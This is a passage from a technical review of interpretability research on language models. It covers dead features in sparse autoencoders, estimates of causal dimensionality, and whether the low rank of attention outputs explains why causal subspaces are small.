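They expect an SAE trained on the attention output to find the same features, because $O$ is a linear function of $Z$. This may not hold for features along directions that the output projection maps close to zero. Such features could matter for reconstructing $Z$ but contribute almost nothing to $O$.

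The researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, so the number of features in it doesn't measure how many features the model has. Wang and colleagues also point out that the success of SAEs isn't a direct test of superposition.

### Dead features

Many features in a large dictionary are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as staying inactive over ten million tokens. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active per token, 54.7% are dead for the attention output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8.0% for the residual stream. The table gives the share of dead features at three layers and three levels of sparsity.

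| Activation (effective rank) | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 (2,351) | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 (2,506) | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, layer 23 (2,654) | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 (3,664) | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 (3,611) | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 (3,634) | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

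Attention outputs have more dead features than the residual stream in every comparison, but effective rank doesn't explain the differences between layers. The three residual streams have almost the same effective rank, yet with 32 active features the share of dead features is 46% at layer 15 and less than 1% at layer 23. The attention output of layer 23 has a higher effective rank than that of layer 15 but more dead features in two of the three columns.

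A layer can still have room for more features when a high share of the dictionary's features are dead. At layer 15, with 64 features active per token, about 14,850 remain in use, six times the effective rank. When Wang and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536, the dead share rose from 42% to 67%, but the number of features in use also rose, from about 9,600 to 21,300. The effective rank of the activations stayed the same.

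### Starting in the active subspace

An SAE normally starts with random feature directions. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only 19% of its squared length in the 768 directions along which the attention output varies most. Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch produces dead features, and they propose a remedy called active subspace initialisation:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
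2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variance, and keep the top 768 as the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project them onto this subspace, replacing $W_D$ with $W_DVV^\top$ (here each row of $W_D$ is one feature's direction).
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train as usual.

The projection affects only the starting point, so training can move features out of the subspace. Values between 256 and 2,048 also worked in place of 768.

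With 32,768 features and 50 active at a time, the ordinary SAE had about 16,100 dead features and the SAE with the new initialisation had four. Initialising the SAE in a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the benefit depends on which directions are used, not just on how many. The new initialisation made little difference on the residual stream of the same layer.

The largest test used a dictionary of about a million features for the same layer's attention output. Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% by changing both the initialisation and the optimiser, since many features remained dead with the new initialisation alone. Standard optimisers keep running averages of each feature's past gradients and continue to apply them while the feature is inactive, which can lead to damaging updates. The replacement, SparseAdam, updates a feature's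 weights and averages only when the feature is active.

Reviving dead features adds many working features but improves the reconstruction only slightly. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, it cut the reconstruction error by 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317 of the variance, and reduced the increase in language-model loss by 6%. Most of the revived features therefore refine a reconstruction that the other half of the dictionary already provided.

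An older remedy starts features in ordinary random directions and adds a loss term that penalises them for staying inactive. In the same test, it left only about 55 dead features. At layer 7 it left 98, compared with 5,308 for the new initialisation, although its reconstruction was slightly worse. Neither remedy changes the rank of the activations, so low rank alone can't make dead features unavoidable.

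Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have found a correlation and not established its cause, though elsewhere in the paper they call low rank a root cause. They suggest optimisation dynamics or competition between features as possible explanations. One possibility is that features pointing mostly along low-variance directions start with weak scores. Because only the top $k$ features are used in the reconstruction, these features may repeatedly be left out and never receive a useful gradient. The initialisation experiment fits this account, but it varies the starting directions and not the rank. A more direct test would be to rescale the activations to equal variance in every direction and check whether the dead features disappear.

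The researchers also looked for features in what they call the dead subspace, the directions in which the attention output hardly varies. Among tens of thousands of living features, with or without the new initialisation, none had a cosine above 0.15 with this subspace. A random direction has a cosine of about 0.16 with a subspace of only 100 dimensions. They suggest that the signal there may be too weak for the SAE to learn, or that the subspace may contain only small parts of features. Under either explanation, the model could still use these directions. The SAE is trained to minimise squared error, and learning a low-variance direction reduces that error very little, even if later layers depend on the direction.

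### Causal dimensionality

An SAE feature may be active without affecting the model's output, so counting features doesn't count causal directions. Sarkar and Deka's causal dimensionality starts from the Jacobian $J_L(x)$, the matrix that converts a small change in the residual stream at layer $L$ into changes in the output scores. Averaging over texts gives their sensitivity matrix:

$$\Sigma_L = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_L(x)^\top J_L(x)\right].$$

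Causal dimensionality, $\kappa$, is the effective rank of $\Sigma_L$. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top\Sigma_Lv$ is the average squared change in the output scores per unit of movement along $v$, for small movements. The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are the squares of the Jacobian's singular values, so $\kappa$ is the squared version of effective rank.

Because $\kappa$ is computed from an average over texts, it counts directions that matter only in some contexts. If only one direction matters in half the texts, and only a perpendicular direction matters equally strongly in the other half, $\kappa$ is 2 even though each text has a single active direction.

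Sarkar and Deka judged that an exact calculation would take too much compute, about 2,300 backward passes per input. Instead, they counted features in seven SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of a measure of output change, then averaging the absolute value over 200 prompts. This score approximates the effect of intervening on the feature and takes less compute. On a sample of 1,000 features, ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.84 with ranking by real interventions.

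A feature counts as causally active if its score exceeds a threshold, set so that 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary pass and kept the same for the larger ones. When the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of features that fire on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, while the number of causally active features grew only 4.35-fold.

Their proposed explanation is that a larger dictionary keeps adding features but eventually exhausts the causal directions. If so, the causal count should level off at $\kappa$. They fit the curve

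$$N(m) = \kappa\left(1-e^{-m/\tau}\right)$$

to the counts for the four largest dictionaries, where $m$ is the dictionary size. The fit gives $\tau = 881{,}000$ and $\kappa \approx 1{,}990$, or 86% of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

### Problems with the estimate of 1,990

The counts show why the interval around this estimate is so wide (545 to 5,130, or 0 to 4,225 by another calculation). The last column below gives the published curve's predictions.

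| Features in dictionary | Features above threshold | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 892 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

The count nearly doubled the last time the dictionary size doubled, so the data show no levelling-off. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which has two parameters and is fitted to only four points. At one of those points, 131,072 features, the curve predicts barely half the observed count. Sarkar and Deka leave the three smallest dictionaries out of the fit because they attribute the initial fall in the count to feature splitting, where two weaker features replace one strong one.

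The larger problem, which a better fit wouldn't solve, is that the number of features above a threshold isn't a number of dimensions. Under superposition, several causal features can share the same few directions. For example, when Sarkar and Deka used SAEs that didn't keep the number of active features constant, 28,801 features passed the threshold, over twelve times the model's width. They correctly reply that features aren't independent dimensions, but the same objection applies to the curve that gives 1,990. Their proof that the count converges to a number of dimensions assumes that the dictionary eventually covers every causal direction, but it doesn't show that each direction will contribute only one feature.

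Their controls lead to the same conclusion. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040, more than the number of dimensions in the model, although the model hadn't changed. In a synthetic test with 50 known causal directions in 64 dimensions, none of the 24 trained SAEs recovered any of them. The count also depends on how the SAE was trained. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that feature directions from SAEs with fewer active features had a greater effect on the output.

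The participation ratio of about 280 measures how unevenly the attribution scores are spread over features, not how the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_L$ are spread over directions. It therefore doesn't help narrow the estimate of $\kappa$, either as a second estimate or as a lower bound.

Gemma-2-9B also had exactly 328 causally active features, because Sarkar and Deka set a new threshold for each model at the top 2% of scores, and 2% of 16,384 is 328. The same choice fixes the count at every layer and largely determines the finding that about 98% of active features in a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary are causally inert. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gives 336 features, so the scores may have similar distributions in the two models. This single comparison at one dictionary size doesn't show that causal dimensionality stays constant as models grow.

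The slower growth of high-scoring features is better supported, but it depends on the threshold. At the chosen threshold and at stricter ones, the count grew by a factor of 3.1 to 4.4, well below the 15.6 for firing features. At a threshold ten times lower, it grew by a factor of 21.4, faster than the firing features, and Sarkar and Deka report that the result failed their preregistered robustness test. An appendix reports a steadier ratio of 4.0 to 4.7 but gives two different ranges for the thresholds tested. So larger dictionaries in this model mostly add features with weak effects. This is useful to know about SAEs, but it doesn't show whether the layer has 300, 1,000 or 2,000 causal dimensions.

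### Other estimates of total causal dimension

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculate sensitivity from the model itself and don't need an SAE. For an activation $h$ in one context, they define

$$G_h = J_h^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J_h,$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. The matrix in brackets discards changes that don't affect the probabilities, such as raising every output score by the same amount. Sarkar and Deka's $\Sigma_L$ counts those changes as causal effects.

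The median participation ratio of $G_h$ was 24.8 for Gemma-2-9B, 47.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.1 for Mistral-7B and 23.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B, or roughly 1% of each model's width. The ratio rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. $G_h$ also closely predicted how much moving activations in random directions changed the output.

The small numbers may partly reflect how few tokens are plausible at any one point. If a model divides all its probability among $n$ tokens, the matrix in brackets has rank $n-1$, so at most $n-1$ directions can affect the next-token probabilities to first order. With two plausible tokens, there is only one such direction, however many dimensions the residual stream has.

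These figures are compatible with an estimate in the thousands, because they describe one context at a time and Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive subspace changes with context. Suppose every context has 30 equally sensitive directions. If all contexts share them, the average over contexts also has 30. If 100 contexts use mutually perpendicular sets, the average has 3,000. The total therefore depends on how much the subspaces overlap, which the per-context figures don't measure.

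The participation ratio also gives little weight to weakly sensitive directions. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) measured the eigenvalues of a related sensitivity matrix at the output end of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The kth largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/k for k between 2 and 80. If we extend this pattern to 4,096 eigenvalues for illustration, the participation ratio is 48, but the squared effective rank that Sarkar and Deka use is about 430.

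Picozzi instead uses a soft count that depends on a chosen resolution $\alpha$:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\alpha) = \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

Each direction counts as nearly one if its eigenvalue is far above $\alpha$, and as nearly zero if its eigenvalue is far below. For the same 4,096 eigenvalues, with the largest set to 1, the count is about 60 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 370 at 0.01 and 1,630 at 0.001. A spectrum that falls this gradually has no natural boundary between causal and inert directions, so a total causal dimension means little unless the researcher also states the smallest effect that counts.

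Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) report the lowest figures in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to see how a small change spreads to the final residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the squared effective rank of the product was 6.7 when the change started at the first layer and about 436 when it passed through only the last layer. Much of this narrowing comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the squared effective rank across all layers was about 42 after training and 326 at random initialisation.

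Fernando and Guitchounts overstate their result when they conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive in Llama. Effective rank doesn't count surviving directions, and it can be low even when many survive if a few are amplified much more than the rest. They also calculated each Jacobian with a single token as context, so attention couldn't move information between tokens. They averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts, which can cancel effects that have opposite signs in different contexts. $\Sigma_L$ avoids this cancellation because it averages $J^\top J$, which squares the effects.

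All these methods consider only small changes, and most directions in activation space may never occur in real activations. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was much more sensitive to movement along differences between real activations than along random directions. Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means directions for known concepts affected the output 90% more strongly than random ones.

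A direct estimate of $\Sigma_L$ could be much cheaper than the exact calculation that Sarkar and Deka rejected. Let $u$ be a random vector with an independent standard normal entry for each token in the vocabulary. One backward pass gives $J^\top u$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[J^\top u\,u^\top J\right] = J^\top J.$$

One such vector from each of several hundred thousand text positions would therefore give an unbiased estimate of $\Sigma_L$ without an SAE, threshold or fitted curve. The estimate's effective rank would still be somewhat biased by the finite sample, as with activations, but researchers could check this bias by doubling the number of vectors.

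## Whether low rank explains the small size of causal subspaces

If a variable reaches later layers only through the output of one attention layer, and that output lies in a subspace of $r$ dimensions, then swapping those $r$ dimensions between two runs must transfer the variable. Its mediator dimension is therefore at most $r$. This containment bound is the best argument for attributing small causal subspaces to low-rank attention outputs.

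To derive it, write the residual stream after the layer as $h = x + o$, where $o$ is the attention output and $x$ is everything already in the stream. If the variable arrives only through $o$, two prompts that differ only in that variable have the same $x$. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the $r$ dimensions. The difference $h_s - h_b = o_s - o_b$ lies in their span, so

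$$h' = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b) = h_s.$$

The swap reproduces the source activation exactly, and therefore $k \le r$.

The argument is valid, but the bound is very loose. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, $r$ is about 2,500 and the width is 4,096, so low rank lowers the limit by a factor of 1.6. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to four requires a factor of 1,024, and reducing them to one requires a factor of 4,096. Low rank therefore leaves a factor of roughly 600 to 2,500 unexplained.

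Even a factor of 1.6 is an overestimate, because an effective rank of 2,500 doesn't mean that the outputs fit inside 2,500 dimensions. Counting the roughly 1,600 directions that recover 99% of the loss would instead give a factor of 2.6.

The bound also weakens when several attention layers carry the variable. Steele and colleagues found that a few heads in layers 31 to 33 of Qwen2.5-3B write the real and painted colours. If each of those layers wrote to a different subspace with 60% of the stream's dimensions, any two of them could together span the whole stream, and containment would give no limit.

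### A limit set by the number of values

The limit of $m-1$ dimensions for a variable with $m$ values is much tighter. It follows if each value $v$ shifts the activation by its own mean vector $\delta_v$, so that $h = c + \delta_v$, where $c$ is everything that doesn't depend on the variable. Every difference between two shifts is a combination of the $m-1$ vectors $\delta_2-\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m-\delta_1$, because

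$$\delta_i - \delta_j = (\delta_i-\delta_1) - (\delta_j-\delta_1).$$

The differences therefore span at most $m-1$ dimensions. Let $P$ be the projection onto that span. Swapping it gives

$$h' = h_b + P(h_s-h_b) = c_b + \delta_{v_s} + P(c_s-c_b).$$

If the two prompts differ only in the variable, the last term is zero and $h'$ is exactly the activation that the base prompt would have with the new value. The derivation doesn't depend on the width of the model or the rank of any layer.

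For $m = 2$, such as singular and plural, there is one difference, and its span is a line. For $m = 5$, the differences span at most four dimensions. If the five shifts are unit vectors along perpendicular directions, the differences span exactly four, because the coordinates of each difference along those directions add up to zero. The differences span only two dimensions if the shifts are at the corners of a regular pentagon, and one if they lie along a line.

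In the colour experiments, the limit is one dimension if the swapped activation holds only a choice between reality and the painting, and three if it already holds one of the four possible colours. Steele and colleagues tried one, two and four dimensions but not three, and one was nearly enough, so their results fit either possibility.

The derivation assumes that the variable's shift adds to everything else. Steele and colleagues tested this for the object in the sentence and the context in which its colour holds. A sum of one vector for the object and one for the context accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in three model families.

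### Where the count fails

The term $P(c_s-c_b)$ is harmless only if the contribution from the rest of the prompt barely varies within the span. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference-of-means swap failed but a swap along another single direction worked, so one dimension was enough, but the difference of means gave the wrong direction.

Interactions between variables can raise the count. If the shift depends on the context, each of $C$ contexts may have its own set of differences, and the limit becomes $C(m-1)$. Steele and colleagues computed the direction from reality to the alternative for ten kinds of context, including paintings, beliefs and dreams. These directions would need ten dimensions if they were unrelated and only one if every context shared the same direction. Their measured effective rank was between four and five, close to the four dimensions that a subspace needed to work across several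 kinds of context on Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-2.8b.

The count also fails for nonlinear encodings. Suppose a network stores "same" as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and "different" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The points for each value average to zero, so the difference between the averages spans no dimensions. But no single direction transfers the variable for every pair of inputs, so an intervention has to replace both coordinates. If the variable is the parity of $n$ such coordinates, it still has only two values, but the intervention has to replace all $n$.

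The carry digit may be a real example. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether distributed alignment search could find the carry in two-digit addition. Although the carry has only two values, the best layer reached 35% interchange accuracy in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1. Swapping the entire activation gave 35% and 45%. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it nonlinearly.

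Later benchmark entries give some support to nonlinear encodings in general. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions locate variables substantially better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry instead of one global set of directions, and its features beat those of sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points on multiple-choice questions. But Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible nonlinear functions can also fit networks that don't compute the variable, so better scores alone aren't enough to establish how a model encodes it.

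### The narrow input of the reading head

Another possible explanation is that one head's query can read at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. If the variable affects the output only through a single query, 128 dimensions are enough to transfer it in Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the limits for that model.

| Source of the limit | Largest $k$ allowed | Reduction from full width |
|---|---|---|
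| Effective rank of the attention output, treated as a hard limit | about 2,500 | 1.6 times |
| Directions that recover 99% of the loss | about 1,600 | 2.6 times |
| Query of a single reading head | 128 | 32 times |
| Variable with five values | 4 | 1,024 times |
| Variable with two values | 1 | 4,096 times |

The reading head limits the size of a causal subspace more tightly than the rank of the attention output does, but this limit is still 32 times the dimension of a four-dimensional subspace. It also applies only when a single head reads the variable.

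The subspace that attention writes to may also be hard to distinguish from the one that the MLP reads from. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studied small transformers with a width of 128 and compared the 11 strongest directions that attention writes with the 11 that the MLP reads. The angles between the two subspaces had a mean cosine of 0.92, while two random subspaces would average below 0.3. If larger models behave the same way, the attention output could appear to confine a variable to a small subspace when the MLP's input confines it equally well.

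How an activation is used downstream influences how many of its dimensions matter. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) trained networks to compress GPT-2's residual stream into a few coordinates while preserving a chosen quantity. At a middle layer, about six coordinates were enough to predict much of the model's uncertainty about the next token, but preserving the full set of next-token probabilities required hundreds. The activations and their rank were the same in both cases. The coordinates can be nonlinear, so six isn't a mediator dimension, but the contrast shows that an activation's rank is a poor predictor of how many dimensions a particular use requires.

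### Smaller subspaces at lower-rank sites

If low rank keeps causal subspaces small, the same variable should occupy fewer dimensions in an attention output than in the MLP output of the same layer or in a residual stream of higher rank. If the $m-1$ limit keeps them small, the number of dimensions should not differ between these sites.

The published experiments don't make this comparison. Steele and colleagues searched one layer's residual stream in each model. *MIB* uses attention heads for the task of naming a gift's recipient and the residual stream for its other tasks, so the task changes along with the site.

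The expected difference is also tiny for small subspaces. Attention outputs have about 66% to 76% of the effective rank of MLP outputs. If $k$ scaled in proportion to effective rank, a variable that took four dimensions in the MLP output would take about three in the attention output. A search over only 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions would miss this difference.

A related prediction is that $k$ rises with effective rank across layers and models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of the attention output is 13% higher at layer 23 than at layer 7. If $k$ rose in proportion, four dimensions would become 4.5, which is too small a difference to test the prediction well. Variables with $k = 1$ are also poor tests, because no layer can carry them in less than one dimension.

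Large subspaces would provide a better test. The concept subspaces that Xu and colleagues found get slightly smaller in wider models, which counts against the prediction. But they didn't measure the rank of the attention outputs, and the sizes they report aren't mediator dimensions. In Llama-3.1-70B, they found that the number of components needed to explain 95% of the residual stream's variance rises sharply in the middle layers. Searching for the smallest working subspace before and after that rise would show whether $k$ rises too, at least in the residual stream.

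### Variables in high-variance directions

Low rank could limit a mediator's size only if the mediator lies mostly in the directions where the attention output varies strongly. One can look for this by checking whether the output's principal components are good candidates for causal variables.

*MIB* includes a method that learns which entries of an activation to swap, using either the original coordinates or the principal components. Principal components generally gave no improvement, and distributed alignment search did best overall. For the continent of a city in Gemma-2, average accuracy across layers was 63% with principal components, 66% with the original coordinates and 75% with distributed alignment search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, similarly concludes that principal components generally perform worse than simple methods trained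 on labelled examples.

The mask test is weaker evidence against low rank than it may appear. A mask can select low-variance as well as high-variance components, so the test shows that variables don't line up with individual components. A variable that mixes the top ten components equally would fit the low-rank explanation but still be hard to select with a mask.

Quemy tested high-variance directions more directly. In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream has two directions that hold 90% of the variance. Removing all variation along them left predictions essentially unchanged. Quemy then moved the activations by the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the next-token probabilities:

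| Directions moved along | Average change in predictions (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight directions to which the output is most sensitive | 6.0 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| Eight directions with the most variance | 0.12 |

The highest-variance directions had about a fifth of the effect of random ones. But in the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Quemy found that the 32 directions of greatest variance preserved predictions about as well as the 32 chosen for their effect on the output scores.

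The extremely long vectors of a few tokens may produce much of this mismatch. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for about 93% of the variance in some middle layers of Pythia-160M, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained copies. After the final normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, the share is 6%. Wang and colleagues removed extreme vectors before measuring attention outputs, so their 60% figure isn't directly comparable with findings about the top components of an unfiltered residual stream.

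### Keeping only the top components

A low-rank explanation also implies that a causal intervention should still work after projection onto the top components, because the removed components would not contain the variable.

For the residual stream, the projection itself badly damages the model. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the top principal components between blocks 3 and 8 of GPT-2. Perplexity rose from 47 to 524 with 64 components, which hold about 99% of the variance, and to 145 with 256 components, which hold about 99.9%. Quemy found that, across six models, staying within 5% of the original perplexity requires roughly 70% to 90% of the stream's width.

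Salfati, who works for a company that develops compression methods, also reports only 4% overlap between the 128 highest-variance directions in Mistral 7B and the 128 that best predict a later layer. If overlap is measured as an average squared cosine, two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3%. The 4% figure may be unreliable because the fit used 8,192 tokens for a model of width 4,096, and a search for predictive directions can easily fit noise with so few tokens.

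For attention outputs, by contrast, the top 39% of directions by variance recover 99% of the loss in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so variance is a reasonable guide to importance there. This is the best evidence for the low-rank explanation among these tests, but the loss test could miss a variable that matters only in one rare task.

Researchers could test the prediction with little extra work. After learning a causal direction in an attention output, they could measure how much of its squared length lies in the top 1,600 directions. A random direction would have 39% there on average. They could then swap activations along only that part of the direction, rescaled to unit length, and compare the effect with that of swapping along the remaining part. If the top part transfers the variable on new prompts and the other part does not, the mediator lies within the top 1,600 directions, as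 it should if low rank explains the small size of causal subspaces.

### Low-variance directions with large effects

Weak directions can matter a lot in other parts of a transformer. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) divided the singular values of Pythia's weight matrices into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. In the matrices into and out of the MLP's hidden layer, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing groups from the middle of the range.

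They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. The fine-tuned model evidently depended on weight directions with small singular values, so a variable learned during fine-tuning might be missing from the top components.

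Attention output projections were the exception. Staats and colleagues found that only a few of these matrices' singular values had much effect on Pythia's perplexity. In the layers they examined most closely in Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B, the singular values stayed within the range expected of a random matrix. This fits the calculation that a random output projection would by itself reduce effective rank to about 80% of the width.

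These experiments remove directions from weights, and a small singular value in a weight matrix doesn't guarantee low variance in the activations. But Wang and colleagues found that the low-variance directions of attention outputs come mainly from the output projection, so the two are closely related there. The results therefore suggest that most of these directions have little effect on ordinary text, though a few could still matter for particular tasks.

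A direction can also have large effects without directly influencing the next-token scores. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of residual stream directions that least affect the output of Llama 2's final scoring matrix. Removing them raised the loss sharply. These directions hold the signal that marks the first token as an "attention sink", a token that heads attend to when there is nothing useful to retrieve.

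To confirm this, Cancedda swapped the same components between different texts instead of removing them. The swap changed every token except the first, whose vector is the same in all texts. The sharp rise in loss disappeared. When he kept the sink directions and removed a quarter of the others after layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The sink directions show a different danger in discarding directions by a simple ranking. Their variance is not low, since the first token's vector is exceptionally long, but a ranking by direct effect on the output scores would place them last because they act through the attention of later layers.

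### Templated prompts

Experiments that search for causal variables usually use prompts built from a template. This makes the activations low-dimensional regardless of the model's attention layers.

Imagine a template with 20 possible nouns, two slots that each take one of four colours, and two possible clause orders. If every choice adds its own fixed vector, the activations at a given token span at most

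$$19 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 26$$

dimensions after centring. The limit is the same for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A layer that can write in 2,500 dimensions and one that can write in all 4,096 would both have room to spare, so the difference between them could hardly affect the experiment. Interactions between the choices would add dimensions, but their number would still depend on the template.

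Lee and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such restrictions using generated sentences with 12 variable positions and 50 possible words for each. In other versions, they tied the words together in blocks of two, three or four, which reduced the number of independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3 but kept the frequency of each word the same. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of components needed for 99% of the variance fell at every layer as the number of independent choices decreased.

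This number follows the surface variety of the text more than its meaning. Shuffling the words within each sentence increased it, even though the shuffled text was nonsense. In seven of nine models, it also correlated at 0.86 or higher with the dataset's size after compression with an ordinary file compressor.

Templates can produce a misleading correlation between rank and $k$. A simple template lowers the rank of every activation and tends to limit the variable to a few values. If a researcher measured rank and $k$ on the same prompts across several tasks, simpler tasks would have low rank and small causal subspaces even if neither caused the other. Measuring rank on ordinary text avoids part of this problem, but that rank no longer describes the activations in the experiment.

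More varied prompts test a subspace more strictly. For facts about cities, *MIB* takes half of its source texts from random Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. Alignment search reached 64% to 85% at the best layer for these facts, compared with 91% to 100% for variables in multiple-choice questions. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap is consistent with a linear subspace fitting a template better than it fits ordinary text.

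The cleanest test of the low-rank explanation would vary the rank and keep the task fixed. Researchers could train several copies of a small model, each with a different limit on the rank of the output projection, then search for the same variable in each copy using the same varied prompts. If $k$ for a two-valued variable stayed at one until the limit was severe enough to hurt performance on the task, low rank would not be the reason $k$ is small.

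### Where low rank matters

Low rank can make causal subspaces easier to find. Boundless DAS learns a rotation of the entire activation space. This rotation has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Restricting the search to the top 1,600 directions of the attention output lowers this to about 1.3 million and removes many of the dormant directions that can mislead a search. The restriction could exclude a real variable, so researchers would need to repeat a failed search in the full space.

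Low rank also affects the choice of random controls. If 60% of the directions hold 99% of the variance, a random swap within those directions moves the activation by about 65% more in squared distance than one in the full space, so a control from the full space is slightly too easy to beat. Matching the variance of each control direction to that of the learned one would be fairer still.

A single control is not enough in either case. When Steele and colleagues added random vectors of equal length at one layer, three draws changed between 2% and 57% of answers. The apparent success of a learned direction could therefore depend entirely on which draw it was compared with.

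Low rank may have a more direct role when many heads write the same variable. Suppose 12 heads write a two-valued variable, with strengths that vary separately from prompt to prompt because each head distributes its attention differently. Copying everything they wrote takes up to 12 dimensions if they write along perpendicular directions, but only one if they all write along the same direction. In this case, overlap between heads lowers both the rank of the attention output and the size of the subspace. But the reduction can't exceed the number of heads, and one dimension may be enough even without overlap if later layers read only one combination of the 12 signals.

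The name task in GPT-2 small has this kind of spread. *MIB* examined four heads that affect which name the model chooses, and found that the position of the repeated name was best matched with three of them and its identity with the fourth. Searching for features within the heads gave a better match than assigning whole heads to the variables. The three heads are in two layers, so a search of one layer's attention output would find only part of the position signal.

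The rank of the attention output becomes the tighter limit only for variables with thousands of values. Even for the 1,854 concepts that Xu and colleagues used, the $m-1$ limit is below 2,500. For the identity of an earlier token, the $m-1$ limit is far above the model's width, because Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A search for how attention copies token identities would therefore test the containment bound much better than another search for a two-valued variable.
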